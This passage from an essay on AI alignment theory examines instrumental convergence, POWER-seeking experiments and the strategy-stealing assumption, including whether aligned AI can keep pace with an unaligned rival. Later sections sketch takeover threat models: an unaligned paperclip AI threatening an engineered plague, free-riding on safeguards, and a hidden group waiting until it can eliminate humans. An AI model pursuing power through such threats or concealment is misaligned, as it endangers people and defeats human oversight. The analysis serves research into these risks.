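Once both agents are in the same region, wanting the same things can bring them into conflict. In Harris's maze experiments, described earlier, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, even though their rewards were independent. This series of experiments, which Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) continued, separates two things that "aligned" can mean. The first is how far the agents' final goals agree, which can be expressed as a correlation between the rewards they get from each state. The second is how far they agree about which states are useful, which appears in how their POWER varies together from state to state.

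The two can differ sharply. Harris and Suo conclude that agents with unrelated goals will usually compete unless someone works to align their final goals. They take this as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. It is evidence that both agents value many of the same positions, which makes it hard for one to match the other by pursuing the same things.

A simple calculation shows how unrelated goals can lead to conflict. Suppose ten outcomes are possible and one of two agents will choose between them. Each agent's reward for each outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the two agents' rewards is ρ. The agent that chooses gets the best of ten draws, which is worth 1.54 on average. The other expects

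1.54 × ρ

If the goals are unrelated, the agent that does not choose expects 0, the same as if the outcome had been picked at random. Neither agent wishes the other harm, but each would give up a good deal to be the one that chooses. At a correlation of 0.9, the agent that does not choose still expects 1.39, so it has little reason to fight over the choice, though that reason disappears only at a correlation of 1.

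The human in Harris's maze model never adapts to the AI because Harris assumes that an AI learns much faster than a person. Harris considers the model more useful for the limiting case, where AI has become far more capable, than for the period leading up to it. Christiano's argument is about people who have their own aligned AI systems, so the experiments are closer to the situation he wants to avoid than to the one his assumption describes. A test of his assumption would give both sides the same ability to learn and vary only their goals.

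Tarsney's definitions of power don't make it rivalrous. Two agents can widen the range of lotteries open to them at the same time, so one can gain power without the other losing any. Information is the clearest of his examples. If both agents learn how to build a better battery, each can still do everything it could do before, and more.

The earlier land example shows when two agents' uses of power conflict. The land will become a forest, a farm or a solar plant, each with probability 1/3, and each agent can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. One agent wants only the forest and the other only the solar plant. If both take the ten points from the farm, the forest and the solar plant each rise to about 43 percent, and both agents are better off. If a farm were impossible, the forest and the solar plant would each start at 50 percent. The agents' ten-point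 moves would then cancel out, and both would have spent resources without gaining anything.

Christiano's view of the long run is closer to the second version. He thinks present actions hardly affect which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Apart from the risk of extinction, he expects today's decisions to matter mainly by changing how much weight different preferences have. If he is right, agents compete for shares of a nearly fixed total. Better batteries for everyone would then increase both agents' power in Tarsney's sense without changing either agent's share.

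Turner and colleagues say that they do not formally understand when agents that seek POWER disempower others, so we cannot use their theorems to determine which version of the land example a real contest resembles. Even if a large majority of goals favour acquiring some resource, two agents might be able to prosper side by side, or they might fight over the only supply.

### A plan the rival is already carrying out

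Suppose a river has one good site for a dam, and whoever owns it controls the region's electricity. Buying the site is an excellent plan for either agent, given almost any goal. But once the rival has bought it, the aligned agent gains nothing by trying the same plan.

Taylor's theorem still holds when only one group can win the prize, provided that everyone acts at the same time. If 100 equally matched groups bid for the site, there is a 99 percent chance that one of the 99 human groups wins it, which satisfies the theorem because the theorem guarantees only an expected share. But if owning the dam decided everything that followed, humans would have a 99 percent chance of the whole future and a 1 percent chance of none of it, which many people would think worse than a guaranteed 99 percent of it. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies if the rival has already bought the site, because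 the players are then not in symmetric positions.

Being late does much less harm when there is plenty for everyone. An aligned agent that begins one period after its rival, with the same initial stock and doubling rate, will have half as much as the rival in every later period. If all 99 human groups were one period late, their combined share would fall from 99 to 98 percent and stay there. An agent that waits to see what works before copying it is delayed in this way only once. An aligned AI that finds the plan by its own reasoning, as Christiano intends, need not be delayed at all, though it would still be too late to claim a dam that someone else already owned.

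Some plans stop working when too many agents adopt them. Replies to Taylor's post point out that a majority coalition can get less than its proportional share, as in this five-player game. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money equally. If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays. Two players form an alliance and pick different colours. The other three also form an alliance, and two of them copy the smaller alliance by picking different colours. Whichever colour the fifth player picks then becomes the more popular one.

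If the fifth player picks blue, the three players who picked blue lose $1 each and the two who picked red gain $1.50 each. Both pairs are 50 cents ahead, so copying has worked for the pair that did it. The fifth player's $1 loss covers both pairs' gains. The alliance of three is down 50 cents. If we rescale the payments so that the shares add up to 1, 60 percent of the players end up with half of the value. They would have ended up with none of it if all three had picked blue.

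This is consistent with Taylor's theorem. A coalition with 60 percent of the players contains only one group as large as the opposing side, so k is 2 and the guarantee is one half. The leftover player has no opponent whose position it could match. With 99 players against one, no player is left over.

The theorem also assumes that the total is fixed. Finnveden notes that this isn't true of the real world, where an agent can threaten to destroy value to get a larger share of what remains. In one case on Christiano's list, an AI that cares only about paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague. An aligned AI can't answer with the same threat, because it has to keep people alive and a plague wouldn't hurt its rival. It might threaten the power supply or factories that its rival depends on, and Christiano says the asymmetry could favor either agent. The two agents might take identical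 steps for years before one makes a threat that the other can't match.

Finnveden's other examples involve public goods. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents an expected loss of 5 percent of everyone's resources, which total 100 units. Humans with 99 units would save an expected 4.95 units by paying for it. An unaligned AI with 1 unit would save only 0.05, so it lets the humans pay. Paying once reduces the human share from 99 percent to 98.99 percent. A safeguard that costs about 1 percent of human resources in every period would put humans in the 1 percent column of the earlier table. Humans could copy the AI and refuse to pay, but then everyone would lose an expected 5 percent of their resources.

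Secrecy creates a harder problem. Critics of the assumption have argued that a small unaligned group could hide until it was ready to eliminate the larger side. The humans' equivalent would be to disable the group first, but they would have to know it existed. Christiano can reply that an aligned AI as capable as its rival would foresee such plans and search for hidden opponents before seeing any. But the search would have to cover everyone who might be hiding, while the hidden group already knows where its opponents are. Taylor similarly observes that it seems easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. Her theorem gives the majority its share only if the majority knows how its opponents choose.
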